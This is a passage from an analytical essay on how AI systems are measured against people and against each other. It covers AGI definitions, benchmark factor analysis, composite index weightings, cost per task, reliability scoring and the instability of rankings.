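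Chilson and Schwitzgebel also object that the standard is centred on one species. They ask why apes, which have some general intelligence but can't spell, shouldn't be the standard. People have a very limited working memory, read slowly and soon forget much of what they learn. They can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and almost all their plans would fail in the deep sea. Judging machines only by human tasks is as unfair as a dolphin judging us by how we cope in its environment.

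*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defends human reference points on the grounds that many units began as a convention based on something familiar. James Watt's horsepower started with horses, but it can also measure the power that a mill or a light bulb needs. This answers only half of the complaint, because although a unit can come from one species and still be fair to others, horsepower works because power is a single quantity. Nobody expects it to measure a horse's other abilities, such as jumping fences.

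A human-centred standard is reasonable when it serves a human purpose. A hospital that wants to know whether software can read X-rays, for example, should compare it with radiologists. The objection that such a standard favours one species is valid only against people who treat human performance as the measure of intelligence in general.

### Open problems and coffee mugs

Researchers call an AI system's profile jagged when it combines very high and very low abilities in ways that are unusual among humans. On the high side, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids, and a reported Lean formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to prime numbers. Lean is a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

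Kelly and colleagues at Google wanted to know how often the same kind of model fails at things that most people can do. In one of their questions, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

Kelly and colleagues collected examples of elementary AI mistakes that people had shared widely on social media, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. They kept a question only if it was easy to explain, needed no expertise and would make a failure look absurd. At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. The final test has 544 questions, in groups of four close variants, and they gave it to 18 models.

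The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try, and 100 per cent when allowed several tries. They averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of all wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which uses a larger set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also reports consistent weaknesses.

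Random mistakes explain part of the drop from about 97 per cent to 86, because someone who is right 97 per cent of the time will get four answers in a row right only about 89 per cent of the time. The test also overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general, because its makers chose questions that some model had already failed. They describe the tasks as ones that a majority of people can complete, which is a lower standard than being right every time.

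Current AI is therefore jagged, but the weaknesses of the best models are less severe than the examples on social media suggest. These models can usually count mugs correctly, though they occasionally make mistakes. The combination of abilities is still strange, because a person who could make progress on the Navier–Stokes problem would have little trouble counting mugs. It also fits Chilson and Schwitzgebel's list, nine months earlier, of things that AI systems struggle to interpret reliably, which included everyday visual scenes.

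### What a failure or a success can show

Chilson and Schwitzgebel support their point about odd failures with research on image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet the program labels it completely wrong. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Critics had taken the errors as proof that the programs understood nothing. Optical illusions likewise fool nearly everyone, and nobody treats that as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

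Macphail made much the same point about goldfish and rats, that a single failure proves very little. But an odd mistake may be weak evidence about a system's other abilities and still determine whether the system is fit for a particular job. If a self-driving car regularly overlooks cyclists at dusk, it isn't safe to use at dusk, whatever its other abilities. *Humanity's First Exam* is useful here because it measures failure rates instead of relying on anecdotes. One screenshot of a mistake can't distinguish a model that fails one time in fifty from a model that always fails.

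AI may also be less strange than Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest. Romero and colleagues point to evidence that people and AI systems tend to make errors on the same items, provided that researchers can measure difficulty well. This holds for simple tasks such as addition and anagrams. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has also found that models succeed less often at tasks that take people longer. Neither pattern would appear if difficulty for people and for machines were unrelated, though there are exceptions, such as the coffee mugs.

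Some successes are also better evidence of ability than others. A model may pass an exam because its training text contained very similar questions. But if it proves something nobody had proved before, it can't have copied the proof, so its success is excellent evidence of mathematical ability, though not of visual ability.

### Why an IQ score may not carry over

Chilson and Schwitzgebel use IQ tests as their main example of a high score that proves too little. By 2024, language models could beat the human average on some of these tests. In people, a high score is informative because it correlates with many abilities that the test doesn't measure directly, but this may not hold for machines.

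Shoe size shows how such a correlation can fail. Children with bigger feet know more words because they tend to be older, so shoe size alone is enough for a reasonable guess about a child's vocabulary. The same method would give an absurdly high estimate for a clown in size 20 shoes.

People who are good at repeating digits backwards also tend to reason well. On Kovacs and Conway's theory, this is because both tasks draw on the same processes of attention. A language model can reverse a long string of digits with the whole string still available as text, so it may get full marks without using anything like those processes. Its score therefore doesn't show how well it would do at other tasks that need them. An IQ score would also be hard to interpret, because IQ compares people of the same age and a language model has no age group.

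The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, raised related objections in *Science* in 2023, after reports that models had passed professional exams. The questions might have been in the training data. A model that answered a question correctly might fail when someone reworded it. And a model might get the right answers through a shortcut that the test's makers hadn't noticed. All three can happen with people, but a model may have trained on almost every past law exam on the internet, which few people who pass the exam have read.

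The University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026) calls it fundamentally misleading to benchmark AI with tests of human ability. Its example is an exam whose tasks include translating ancient Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone. We would expect a person who did very well on that exam to be able to do almost anything else that scholars do, but we can't assume that of a model with the same score without testing it.

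### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most explicit attempt to put machines and people on one scale. It defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, the hierarchy of abilities behind many IQ tests, and gives each 10 points. A system that scores 100 counts as AGI.

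| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

OpenAI has since replaced both models with much stronger ones, so these scores are more useful for understanding the measure than for judging current AI. We can also use them to check directly the claim that every overall score has a plausible alternative.

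A company that wants help with desk work might reasonably give each of the first four domains 20 per cent of the total weight and divide the remaining 20 per cent among the other six. Someone who wants a household assistant that watches, listens and remembers might instead give each of the first four 5 per cent and divide the remaining 80 per cent equally among the other six.

| Weighting | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
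|---|---|---|
| Equal, as published | 27 | 57 |
| Desk work | 39 | 79 |
| Household assistant | 21 | 46 |

GPT-5 is about four-fifths of the way to AGI on one weighting and less than halfway on another, and neither weighting is absurd. If each domain must count for at least 5 per cent, its total can be anything from 28.5 to 78.5, depending on how the rest of the weight is divided. The list of domains also affects the result. Merging the two kinds of long-term memory into one domain and weighting the resulting nine equally raises GPT-5's score from 57 to 61.

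Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that a model can have several plausible scores, but that doesn't always mean that several rankings are plausible. GPT-5 is at least as good as GPT-4 in every domain and better in seven, so no weighting of the domains can put GPT-4 ahead.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge these difficulties. They call their weights one of many possible configurations and warn that the total could mislead, since a system could score 90 points and still be unable to store memories, a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend reporting the whole profile. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that under equal weights such a system still earns 9 points for scoring 90 per cent on speed. He doubts that a system that retains nothing between sessions should count as generally intelligent.

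Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the domains but changes the rule for combining them. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. GPT-5's geometric mean is zero because it scores zero for storing memories. Fourati avoids this by putting a floor of one millionth under every score, which gives GPT-5 16 per cent. A floor of 1 per cent would have given it about 39. Much of the result therefore depends on the choice of floor, which is there only to keep a single zero from making the whole score zero.

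Fourati's preferred measure averages over a range of rules, some harsher than the geometric mean and some more lenient, and gives GPT-5 a score of 24 per cent. Fourati supports the measure by noting that GPT-5 scored between about 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to Chollet's grid puzzles. But close agreement with one difficult test is weak support, and GPT-5's full marks in mathematics would support a much higher figure. How far strengths should make up for a weakness depends on the job. Poor memory, for example, would be a serious problem in an assistant that works with someone for months but would hardly matter in a program that translates one letter.

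The scale also has a ceiling. The mathematics domain stops at calculus, so a good student gets the full 10 points, and a system that solves famous open problems would get no more. In the speed domain, GPT-5 gets full marks for reading, writing and arithmetic but none for the other seven items, such as reaction time and moving a mouse pointer. However fast it reads, its score can't go above 3 until it improves on those seven items.

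The comparison with people is rather one-sided because nothing can score more than 10 on any domain, so the imaginary adult who scores 100 matches or beats every possible system on all of them. Hendrycks and colleagues say that current AI is far smarter than educated people at some specific tasks, but the score can't show this. It measures how much of a human profile a system matches, which is worth knowing but doesn't tell us whether the system or the person is more intelligent.

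### Percentiles and rarity

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework, developed at Google DeepMind, that scores AI systems separately on ten faculties, including perception, attention, learning, reasoning and social cognition, without combining the scores into a total. Evaluators would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to the AI system and to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. The system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of people it outperforms.

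Shane Legg, who helped develop this framework, had earlier proposed with Hutter the formula that gives every possible agent a single number. The framework is consistent with that formula but is a much more practical way to judge where a system stands. So far it is mostly a plan. Burnell and colleagues show profiles only for hypothetical systems, and acknowledge large gaps in the available tests for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking).

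A system that scores below the human median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real-world tasks. A system above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many settings, and one in the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone at anything.

Most people don't meet even the lower of these standards. If scores on the ten faculties are normally distributed and correlate at 0.3, as in the earlier example of ten tests, only about 4 per cent of people are above the median on all ten, and about one in 14 million is in the top 1 per cent on all ten. A machine slightly above the median on all ten would therefore have an unusual profile for a person, even though it would sound average.

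Burnell and colleagues also differ from Hendrycks and colleagues over what to test. Many AI products make up for poor memory by keeping notes or feeding long stretches of earlier text back into the model. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "contortions" that hide a weakness. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they admit this is like calling a person more intelligent because she has a calculator. A model with good notes could therefore score close to zero for memory under Hendrycks and colleagues' approach and quite well under Burnell and colleagues'. A buyer should probably care about the whole system, while a researcher who wants to know what the model has learned needs to test it without the notes.

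Romero and colleagues have a more ambitious plan, which is to measure every ability against the whole population of the world. Many claims about "human level" rest on whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students or online workers. Romero and colleagues instead define the level of a test question by how rare it is for people to get it right:

level = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of the world's people who would answer correctly, and B is a base estimated for each ability. If B is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a thousand can answer is at level 3.

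Nobody has given these questions to a sample of all humanity, so Romero and colleagues start from published results, such as those of the PISA tests for schoolchildren. They then ask a language model to estimate how the world's population would do, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting, health and language. To test the method, they had the model predict the results of a full sample from those of a subgroup. The best version made only small errors and mostly kept the questions in the right order. Extrapolating from these samples to the whole world is much harder to check, and it relies on a language model to help set the scale used to measure language models.

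If the method works, it will measure different abilities in comparable units. Romero and colleagues report that, measured this way, current AI stands higher in knowledge than in other abilities. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out an overall ranking that uses such comparisons across abilities, but the comparisons wouldn't determine how much weight knowledge should get relative to reasoning.

Rarity is also a doubtful guide to difficulty. Suppose eight thousand people know the name of a baker in a small town. That is one person in a million, so a question about the baker's name is at level 6, although a child who lives there could answer it. The problem is worst for knowledge, where AI does best. The scales also leave out questions that need pictures, which account for most of the errors in *Humanity's First Exam*.

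### LeCun and Hassabis on whether people are general

All these scales treat people as the model of general intelligence. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* recounts the exchange that followed. LeCun said human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He gave the example of chess, at which people are terrible compared with machines because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory.

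Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but said the brain can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. In this he compared it to a Turing machine, a simple theoretical device that can carry out any computation. He also cited chess in support, because people evolved to hunt and gather yet invented the game.

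*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, argues that what a brain could do with unlimited time, memory and attention is beside the point, because real people have limited amounts of each. Within those limits, it argues, people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and they don't notice the rest. The paper even questions whether Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best human player ever, is any good at chess, since an ordinary chess program is much better.

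Hassabis's critics are right that his standard is too easy to meet. A cheap home computer from the 1980s could also compute anything computable if it had unlimited time and memory, and nobody thinks of it as a general intelligence. But the critics' own standard is too hard to meet. If being general means coping with most possible problems, nothing finite will qualify, and we can't use the word to distinguish a child from Deep Blue. For example, a panel with ten switches has 1,024 settings, and the number of different rules for which settings turn on a light is 309 digits long. Most of those rules follow no pattern, so a person could learn one only by memorising the whole list, and it is hard to see why anyone's intelligence should depend on doing that.

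If generality is a matter of degree, both men can be partly right. People are more general than any other animal and most machines, but they are still hopeless at many things. Even LeCun seems to find the human comparison useful. At Davos in January 2026, he said that training on text alone would never lead to "human-level intelligence" (Fortune, 2026).

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to aim instead at AI that can learn to beat humans at anything important that humans do, and that can also do things humans can't. They would judge such AI by how quickly it learns new tasks. Their proposal is close to Chollet's view and avoids claiming that people are good at everything. But someone still has to decide which tasks are important, and so how much weight each one gets.

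### Which human?

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that AI had already reached human-level intelligence. They pointed out that no person is free of mistakes or an expert in every field, so we shouldn't demand either from a machine. They also argued that a machine doesn't have to think the way people do.

It seems right that an AI system need not be able to do everything to be at human level, since no human can. But the gaps in people's abilities are mostly in specialised subjects, and they differ from person to person. A physicist who speaks no Mandarin can still remember what she agreed with a colleague yesterday. The fact that nobody can do everything is therefore a weak defence of a system that fails at something almost every adult can do.

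Mitchell had already criticised the reasoning behind such claims. In 2021 she listed as a common mistake in AI the idea that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that each success at a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence. She later worried that test questions might appear in a model's training data, but this concern doesn't apply to proofs of open problems. Her concern that models may fail when questions are reworded is still relevant, since even the best models score somewhat lower when they must answer every variant of an easy question correctly.

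Some claims that AGI has arrived come with no argument. On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived", referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given no evidence and no definition. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agrees with Marcus about Huang but criticizes Marcus almost as strongly. Marcus had helped write Hendrycks's definition of AGI, which is based on an educated adult, but then switched to ten requirements from a bet he had made. Several of those look more like requirements for superintelligence.

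The two sides in such disputes often compare AI with different groups of people. Todd observes in *Do we already have AGI?* that for most jobs, employers look for specialists rather than hiring people at random. An earlier Google DeepMind scheme likewise uses skilled people as its benchmark. A system that beats half of them across a wide range of tasks is "competent", one that beats 90 per cent is "expert", and one that beats everyone is superintelligent.

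Comparing an AI system with experts instead of the average person changes its ranking a lot for some abilities and hardly at all for others. The average adult can't translate Finnish into Japanese, so even a poor translation program is far above average, while a professional translator may still be much better than the program. But nearly every adult is an expert at counting mugs, so the expert and average scores are almost the same. Comparison with experts therefore lowers AI's standing mainly in specialised subjects, where it is strongest, and hardly changes its standing in everyday tasks. The same system can do worse than the average person at one task and better than experts at another.

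A third possible standard is society as a whole, which Bostrom includes in his account of AI progress. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude it because they want to compare AI with one educated person, not with the combined knowledge of all educated people.

Test results can obscure whether an AI system is being compared with one person or with a team. Romero and colleagues report that experts average about 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and that leading models score 85 to 88 per cent. Those experts answered questions in their own fields. Hardly anyone is an expert in physics, chemistry and biology at once, so the 70 per cent is a team's score, and a model that beats it has done better than any one member could have done alone. Whether a team's score is the right benchmark depends on whether the model is meant to replace one chemist or the whole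 science faculty.

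## Ranking AI systems against each other

AI models have combinations of abilities that are unusual among people, but they may share much the same strengths and weaknesses with each other. If every model were better at proofs than at counting mugs, and each new model improved on the last at both, one number could rank the models well, even if no number could rank them against people. Researchers can check whether one number is enough much as psychologists do for people, treating each model as a person and each benchmark (a standard test for AI) as a mental test.

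### A common factor among models

In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. They found that three factors, which they named reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling (roughly, skill at predicting text), described the scores better than one did. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. They found that models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and they identified a strong general factor and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading.

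These two results are compatible, because three correlated factors can share a general factor, as in Carroll's hierarchy of human abilities. The second result probably deserves more weight, since the first is based on 29 models, which are very few for separating the factors behind 27 tasks.

In 2025 Alex Kipnis and colleagues showed how much popular benchmarks overlap. Using scores from more than 5,000 models, they cut six benchmarks to less than 3 per cent of their questions and could still estimate a model's full score on each to within a percentage point or two on average. All six consisted of short text questions, so the result is weak evidence about tests that involve pictures or long projects.

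### Shared scale, data and targets

A common factor among models may reflect their size rather than a single ability. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, tended to score higher on the general factor, with diminishing returns. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues reported in 2024 that within a family of models, the main component of the scores rises steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. A sample that mixes small old models with large new ones will therefore show strong correlations between scores on different tests.

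Suppose a model's score on each test is the sum of its scale and a strength specific to that test, and these strengths each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated to scale and to each other. If scale has a variance of 4 across the sample, two tests correlate at 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.8. Someone choosing among this year's largest models sees much less variation in scale. If the variance of scale among those models is 0.25, the same two tests correlate at 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 0.2. This effect, called range restriction, also weakens correlations in studies of hiring.

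Shared data and shared targets could also produce the factor. Most developers train on overlapping collections of text from the internet, and public leaderboards include many modified copies of the same few models, which are no more independent than closely related species. Developers also compete on the same published tests. If every company works on coding, mathematics and science at once, scores in all three will rise together even if training in one does nothing for the others. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, raised this problem in a November 2025 essay. Benchmark scores alone can't show whether skills generalise or developers are working on all of them at the same time.

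If skills generalise, an ability that no developer has tried to improve should get better anyway, but if the factor reflects only shared effort, that ability should not improve. Training a model on one ability and then testing the others would give better evidence than more correlations.

### One number for every model

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to find out how far a single number can go. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

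score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty gets 50 per cent. The slope is steep if the questions are all about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then brings most of them within reach at once.

Their estimates put GPT-4 at 1.60, o1-mini at 2.16 and GPT-5 at 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts scores of 23, 62 and 88 per cent.

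Capability, difficulty and slope are all unknown in advance, so a computer estimates them together. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty for extreme values. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark, but the method can still compare two models with no benchmark in common if other models have scores on benchmarks from both sets.

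The data don't determine the zero or the unit of this scale. Ho and colleagues set the zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, and set the unit by giving that benchmark a slope of 1. So we can't conclude from the scores that GPT-5 is 1.66 times as capable as GPT-4. Differences between scores are meaningful within the model, where o1-mini is about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but replacing σ with a different curve could change the spacing.

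The single number fits well, accounting for an average of 71 per cent of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81 per cent on those with more than 40. If the scores follow a normal distribution, 71 per cent means that the number puts a random pair of models in the right order on a benchmark about 82 per cent of the time. The comparable figure for pairs of people on an IQ battery was 72 to 75 per cent.

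Part of that lead comes from the method, because the predictions were tested on scores that had already been used to make them, a problem that also affected Deaner's ranking of primates. A better check uses METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task can take a human before a model's success rate on it falls below a set level. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to about 60 per cent of the models that had a time horizon and tested it on the rest. Capability accounted for 85 per cent of the variance, against 62 per cent for the median single benchmark.

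The sample runs from Claude 2.0 to GPT-5, models that differ enormously in scale. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gain about 0.55 units a year, while the top ten at the time were all within about 0.2 units of each other. A single score is therefore very good at ranking a new model above one from two years earlier, an ordering few people doubt, but much less useful for choosing among the top ten.

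### Claudiness

Ho and colleagues concede that a single capability score can't capture everything a model can do. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its score predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers call this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on images.

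Burnham found a similar pattern with principal component analysis. His first component was general capability, and his second separated models that were strong at coding and other work with software tools, but weaker at vision and mathematics, from models with the opposite profile. He nicknamed the second component "Claudiness" because Claude models were at one end. Principal components are constructed to be uncorrelated, so general capability and Claudiness were uncorrelated across his sample.

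Claudiness seems to describe what developers had worked on by 2025, not a lasting division between kinds of AI. On Chartography, a test of reading professional charts, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 73.4 per cent for the new model, and Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reports 73.5 for Neon. Reading charts is only one visual skill, and each company reported its own result. Still, the 2025 pattern would not predict that a Claude model would score about the same as a Gemini model on a visual test.

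### Building an index

Most people who compare models use a composite index, which averages several benchmarks. One of the best known is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the index, which weights four categories equally.

| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Weight |
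|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produce reports and spreadsheets for long business projects | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out tasks across business apps | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change code in real open-source projects | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks by typing commands to a computer | 10% |
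| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out expert research workflows | 15% |
| Science | CritPt (hard subset) | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Recall facts without inventing them | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answer expert questions in many subjects | 10% |

Claude Fable 5.2 took first place in November 2026 with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Artificial Analysis placed GPT-6.2 Astra second, and Neon came third with 61.

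A model's total score doesn't show the large differences between its category scores. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated separate scores for the four categories from the published results (Raschka 2026, *AA Intelligence Index*). Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26, with about 41 for knowledge work, 32 for general ability, 19 for coding and 13 for science.

No AI model leads on every test. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a Chinese news report on the index's October launch of version 5, lists the leaders. Claude Opus 5.5 was first overall with 58 and led three of the nine tests, GPT-6 Astra led two, and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro led Terminal-Bench with 67 per cent. Even the two coding tests ranked models differently. On FrontierCode, Kimi scored 25.5 per cent, below the 28 per cent of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose overall score was 14 points lower. Terminal-Bench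 checks whether the finished task passes a set of tests. FrontierCode also assesses whether a project's maintainers would accept the change, so it penalises code that works but is untidy or risky.

The choice of tests can matter more than how they are weighted. On the previous version of the index, the best open model, one whose developer publishes or plans to publish its parameters, was 3 points behind the leader. On version 5 the gap was 12 points. IT之家 attributes the change partly to private questions, because 60 per cent of the index now rests on private tests or hidden answers, which developers can no longer tune their models to. But Artificial Analysis also gave more weight to long practical tasks in the same version, so we can't tell from the gap alone how much of the old score came from familiarity with the questions.

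The index also mainly tests English text. HLE-Diamond and GDP.pdf include some images, but Artificial Analysis otherwise measures vision, speech and other languages separately. The index therefore mostly leaves out one of the abilities that separated Claude from Gemini in 2025.

### Changing the weights

Artificial Analysis publishes its own alternatives to equally weighted categories. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* gives weights for six fields of work, based on how often each ability appears in real tasks. The strategy and operations index gives 35 per cent of its weight to using business apps. The engineering index leaves that test out and gives 55 per cent to science, reasoning and coding.

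The first two columns of scores below come from Artificial Analysis' *Unabhängige Analyse von KI*, as it stood in early November 2026, before the release of Fable 5.2 and Neon. The last two columns re-weight those scores for two imaginary firms, a consultancy that does 80 per cent strategy work and 20 per cent engineering, and an engineering firm that does the reverse.

| Model | Strategy and operations | Engineering | Consultancy | Engineering firm |
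|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61 | 65 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 58 | 51 | 56.6 | 52.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 55 | 42 | 52.4 | 44.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 50 | 55 | 51.0 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 49 | 38 | 46.8 | 40.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 39 | 43 | 39.8 | 42.2 |

Opus ranks first for both firms, but Terra rises from fourth place to second, and Haiku overtakes DeepSeek. Grok is a better choice than Terra only for a firm that does more than about 72 per cent strategy work. The weights explain only part of this, because each field's index also uses different factual questions. For example, a model's knowledge of bridges matters to an engineering firm but not to a consultancy.

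The full snapshot has 15 models, which make 105 pairs. In 81 pairs, one model ranks above the other in all six fields. In the other 24, the order depends on the field. That is far more agreement than we would expect among people, who seldom beat one another on every test. But much of this agreement comes from how the indexes are constructed. The same AA-Briefcase score makes up between 15 and 30 per cent of each of the six indexes, and averaging several tests hides disagreements between those tests.

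A model can lose on one test and still be ahead under almost any sensible weighting. Google DeepMind reports that Neon beat Opus 5.5 by 65.4 to 58.1 on CursorBench, a coding test, and lost by 65.2 to 65.8 on Terminal-Bench 4.1. Opus has the higher weighted average only if Terminal-Bench gets more than 92 per cent of the weight, so someone who cared about both tests would have little trouble choosing Neon.

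### Cost and effort

Buyers have to weigh cost as well as ability. Neon is third on the Intelligence Index, but Google reports that it ranks first, with 58.6, on the Coding Agent Index, a separate Artificial Analysis ranking. It also costs less per task than Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google recommends for the hardest projects. A company with thousands of routine coding jobs might well choose Neon over the models ranked above it on the Intelligence Index.

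Providers charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word, but the price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a task. As The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* explains, Neon costs more per token than Carbon does at its current promotional price, but it uses fewer tokens to finish its work. Artificial Analysis estimates that Neon is about 17 per cent cheaper per task than Carbon, while Google claims 32 per cent at the default setting.

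Most models also have effort settings, so a ranking compares models at particular settings. According to IT之家, moving Opus 5.5 from its lowest setting to its highest adds 23 points to its index score and raises the cost per task from $0.98 to $10.04. At the lowest setting it would therefore score about 35, just below the 36 listed for Haiku 5.5, a much smaller model.

Cost makes some choices easier. Fable 5.1 cost $13.04 per task, the most of the top ten, and ranked below Opus 5.5 in all six professional fields, so someone choosing between them by field score and cost has no reason to pick Fable 5.1. Choosing between Opus and GPT-6 Astra is harder. Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra an index score of 57 at $6.24 per task, while Opus scores one point higher and costs $3.80 more per task. The extra point probably isn't worth the money for sorting email, but it might be for checking the design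 of a bridge, if it reflects a real difference.

### Reliability as a separate dimension

A model that doesn't know an answer can say so or make something up. Artificial Analysis reported in September 2026 that Fable 5.1 answered 67.2 per cent of the questions on AA-Omniscience correctly, then a record, compared with 65.4 per cent for the earlier Fable 5. But when Fable 5.1 didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining 72.6 per cent of the time, compared with 63.6 per cent for Fable 5. As a result, Fable 5.1 answered about 23.8 per cent of all the questions wrongly, and Fable 5 about 22.0 per cent.

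Which model did better depends on how much a wrong answer costs.

| Rule | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 67.2 | 65.4 |
| Subtract one point for each wrong answer | 43.4 | 43.4 |
| Subtract two points for each wrong answer | 19.6 | 21.4 |

The first rule, which favours Fable 5.1, suits someone collecting ideas for a quiz who will check every answer anyway. Something closer to the third suits a lawyer who may not notice an invented case. The Intelligence Index's own rule gives 10 per cent of the total to accuracy and 5 per cent to avoiding wrong answers, which would put Fable 5 slightly ahead on these figures. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin point out more generally that users can't learn from a ranking by total score whether the winner is more accurate but worse at recognising gaps in its knowledge.

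Scoring rules can also magnify small differences in reliability. GDP.pdf has 100 tasks with a total of 1,275 criteria, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion for that task. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 33.2 per cent and Fable 5.1 26.2 per cent. If each task had the average number of criteria, about 13, and a model's mistakes were independent, those scores would correspond to meeting roughly 92 and 90 per cent of the criteria, so the scoring rule would have turned a gap of about two percentage points into one of seven. All-or-nothing scoring is reasonable when one missed exclusion in an insurance policy ruins the answer, but it is misleading when the reader only wants a summary.

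### Diversity against stability

In 2024 Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt studied how easily rankings like these change. They treated the tasks in a benchmark as voters and the models as candidates, so that Arrow's theorem applies. They then measured diversity, which is how much the models' order differs from task to task, and sensitivity, which is how much the overall ranking shifts after a change that should not affect it.

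On a benchmark that averages scores, making some of a task's questions unanswerable can change which system ranks first. Suppose X scores 80 and 40 on two tasks, and Y scores 50 and 60. X leads by a total of 120 to 110. If half the questions on the first task become unanswerable, the scores on that task fall to 40 for X and 25 for Y, and Y leads by 85 to 80. X is still better on the first task and Y on the second, but X's lead on the first task has shrunk from 30 points to 15.

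If a benchmark combines results using only ranks, adding other models can reverse the order of two models already on it. Suppose X beats Y on two tasks and loses on a third. X's ranks add up to 4 and Y's to 5, so X wins with the lower total. Two weak models then join. They come last on the first two tasks but finish between Y and X on the third. X's total rises to 6 while Y's stays at 5, so Y now wins, although neither model's performance has changed.

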